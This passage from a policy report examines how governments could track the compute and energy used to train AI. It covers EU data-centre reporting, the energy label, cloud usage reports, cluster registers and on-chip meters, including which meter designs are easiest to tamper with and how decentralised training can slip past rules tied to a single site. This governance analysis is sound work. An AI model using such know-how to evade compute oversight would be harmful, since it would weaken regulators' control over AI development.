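Unnamed sources in the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* say the Commission privately defends secrecy by arguing that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures. But only 36% of eligible data centres have complied with the existing rules, so secrecy has evidently not persuaded most operators to report, though even fewer might do so without it. Penalties for not reporting would be a more direct remedy.

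Some information about individual sites may soon become public. On 21 September 2026 the Commission presented a label that will grade data centres from A to G, starting in summer 2027. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. Lighthouse Reports objects that the label is based on ratios and hides total consumption, which matters to people who live near a site or want to calculate its carbon footprint. For a training project, an energy-efficiency ratio is more useful than the site's total, provided the label gives the number as well as the letter.

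The European Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres. Its public consultation ends on 14 December 2026, and it plans to publish a proposal in the second quarter of 2027 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Because the standards would apply to buildings, they would still not produce a figure for each customer.

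### Reports from cloud firms

One proposal would require cloud firms to report what each customer uses. Ansari considers this feasible now because the firms already record chip types, chip-hours, network traffic and power draw for billing and fraud detection. However, each firm's records cover only its own customers and leave out machines that contributors own.

Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud firms would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. The firms would not need to see the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a warning at one tenth of it would come after about 7 million H100-hours, assuming 40% utilisation.

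This would spare small customers, but it would not help a project like Covenant-72B complete its energy record. Its participants supplied an average of about 5,400 chip-hours each, roughly what one eight-chip server provides in four weeks. If the law required reports on customers of that size, cloud firms would have to report on many ordinary businesses and university laboratories. The government would learn who was training models and when, and small cloud firms would have to pay for staff and software to produce the reports.

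A narrower duty would improve compute and energy records more. The law could require commercial hardware owners to tell a customer, on request, which chips the customer used, for how many hours, and how much energy they consumed. The customer could then pass these figures to the coordinator. The government would not need a new database, and customers would receive information only about their own use. Small cloud firms without meters could estimate energy from rated power. Coordinators would have less reason to enter "N/A" on the Code of Practice's form or to object that they are responsible for meters they cannot read. The duty would not apply to home computers, so coordinators would still need to cover them in the joining terms.

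### Registering clusters and metering chips

Registering large clusters would serve a different purpose, which is to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep this ability because they may one day want to use it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He argues for acting early because the hardware is still easy to track. A few factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He warns that once chips have spread widely, it may be effectively impossible to reverse the spread.

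The system Barnett describes goes well beyond a register. Governments would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, prohibit training above a compute threshold and restrict research into distributed training. If people could still train dangerous models across smaller clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitor smaller ones or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He acknowledges that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive. Such rules could end an open network's project, and inspecting internet traffic would affect the privacy of people who have nothing to do with AI.

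Barnett also accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit laws based mainly on reporting. His argument depends on the danger of future models, so someone who only wants better energy records has little reason to support such extensive monitoring.

Electricity use could help identify large clusters, since data centres already meter it. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

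Meters inside chips would be more precise. They are also the only one of these proposals that could measure a contributor's own machine without relying on the contributor's honesty. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** An H100 already counts its operations and measures its power draw. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are the easiest to tamper with.
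- **Many small security blocks.** Thousands of blocks spread across the chip would each check that it had permission to run. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but would have no single protective casing.
- **A separate guard processor.** A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect, but a single fault could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

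Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them. On that timetable, they would become widespread five and a half to eight years after work began, and volunteers with older graphics cards would wait longer.

Even a perfect meter would not produce the figure the EU wants because, like any hardware-based count, it would include recomputed activations and failed experiments. It would also include computation used for games, so the coordinator would still need session records. A meter that reported to an authority would reveal when someone at home was using their computer. Some proposals go further and would make a chip stop automatically after a set number of operations. Few volunteers would accept this on a machine they also use for other things.

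### The case for dropping compute thresholds

Ball would prefer laws not to depend on compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional, he accepts that they were a reasonable first way to identify the few largest AI companies. But compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. A higher threshold would miss some capable models, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. Ball cites models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Models that spend longer reasoning about each answer also gain abilities that their training compute does not reflect. Splitting a run across many sites can also weaken rules that apply to one site or one cloud customer at a time.

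Barnett's figures support the argument about efficiency, although he wants stricter controls. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the slowest rate and 2.8 × 10^22 at the fastest, which is about as much as Pluralis-8B.

Compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites, and governments can keep track of their chip purchases. Cloud firms know who rents large amounts of computing power and could share that information through a government programme. Sites working together on a frontier model would also need large fibre-optic links,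 which are hard to build in secret.

Their argument about ownership still looks strong for the largest models. The 28,000 B200s in the earlier calculation would draw about 28 megawatts for the chips alone, and few organisations could supply that many. The argument about fibre is weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over ordinary internet links. Ball wrote that nobody knew whether a run could span different companies' data centres or different types of chip. Independent participants have since trained Covenant-72B together, and Pluralis-8B was trained on several types of graphics card, though both are far smaller than a frontier model. Transformer also warns that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make decentralised runs harder for governments to monitor.

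Ball's point about decentralised training applies mainly to duties on hardware owners. A cloud firm or data centre may see only a small part of a run. But the model's total training compute is the same wherever the chips are, and the coordinator can calculate it from the training record. Decentralisation therefore weakens laws that place the duty on the developer, such as the AI Act and SB 53, much less than it would weaken a rule about clusters.

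His efficiency argument is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every chip were in one building. But it concerns which models should face extra safety duties, and a government could change how it selects those models and still require a record of compute and energy. One alternative is to add a cost test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. Because the bill valued compute at market prices, the amount of compute needed to meet the cost test would have risen as chips became cheaper.

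By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold meets the first requirement well and, for open projects, the second. Testing what models can do would be more direct, but it can't firmly establish whether the law applies until the model exists, which is too late to start collecting meter readings.
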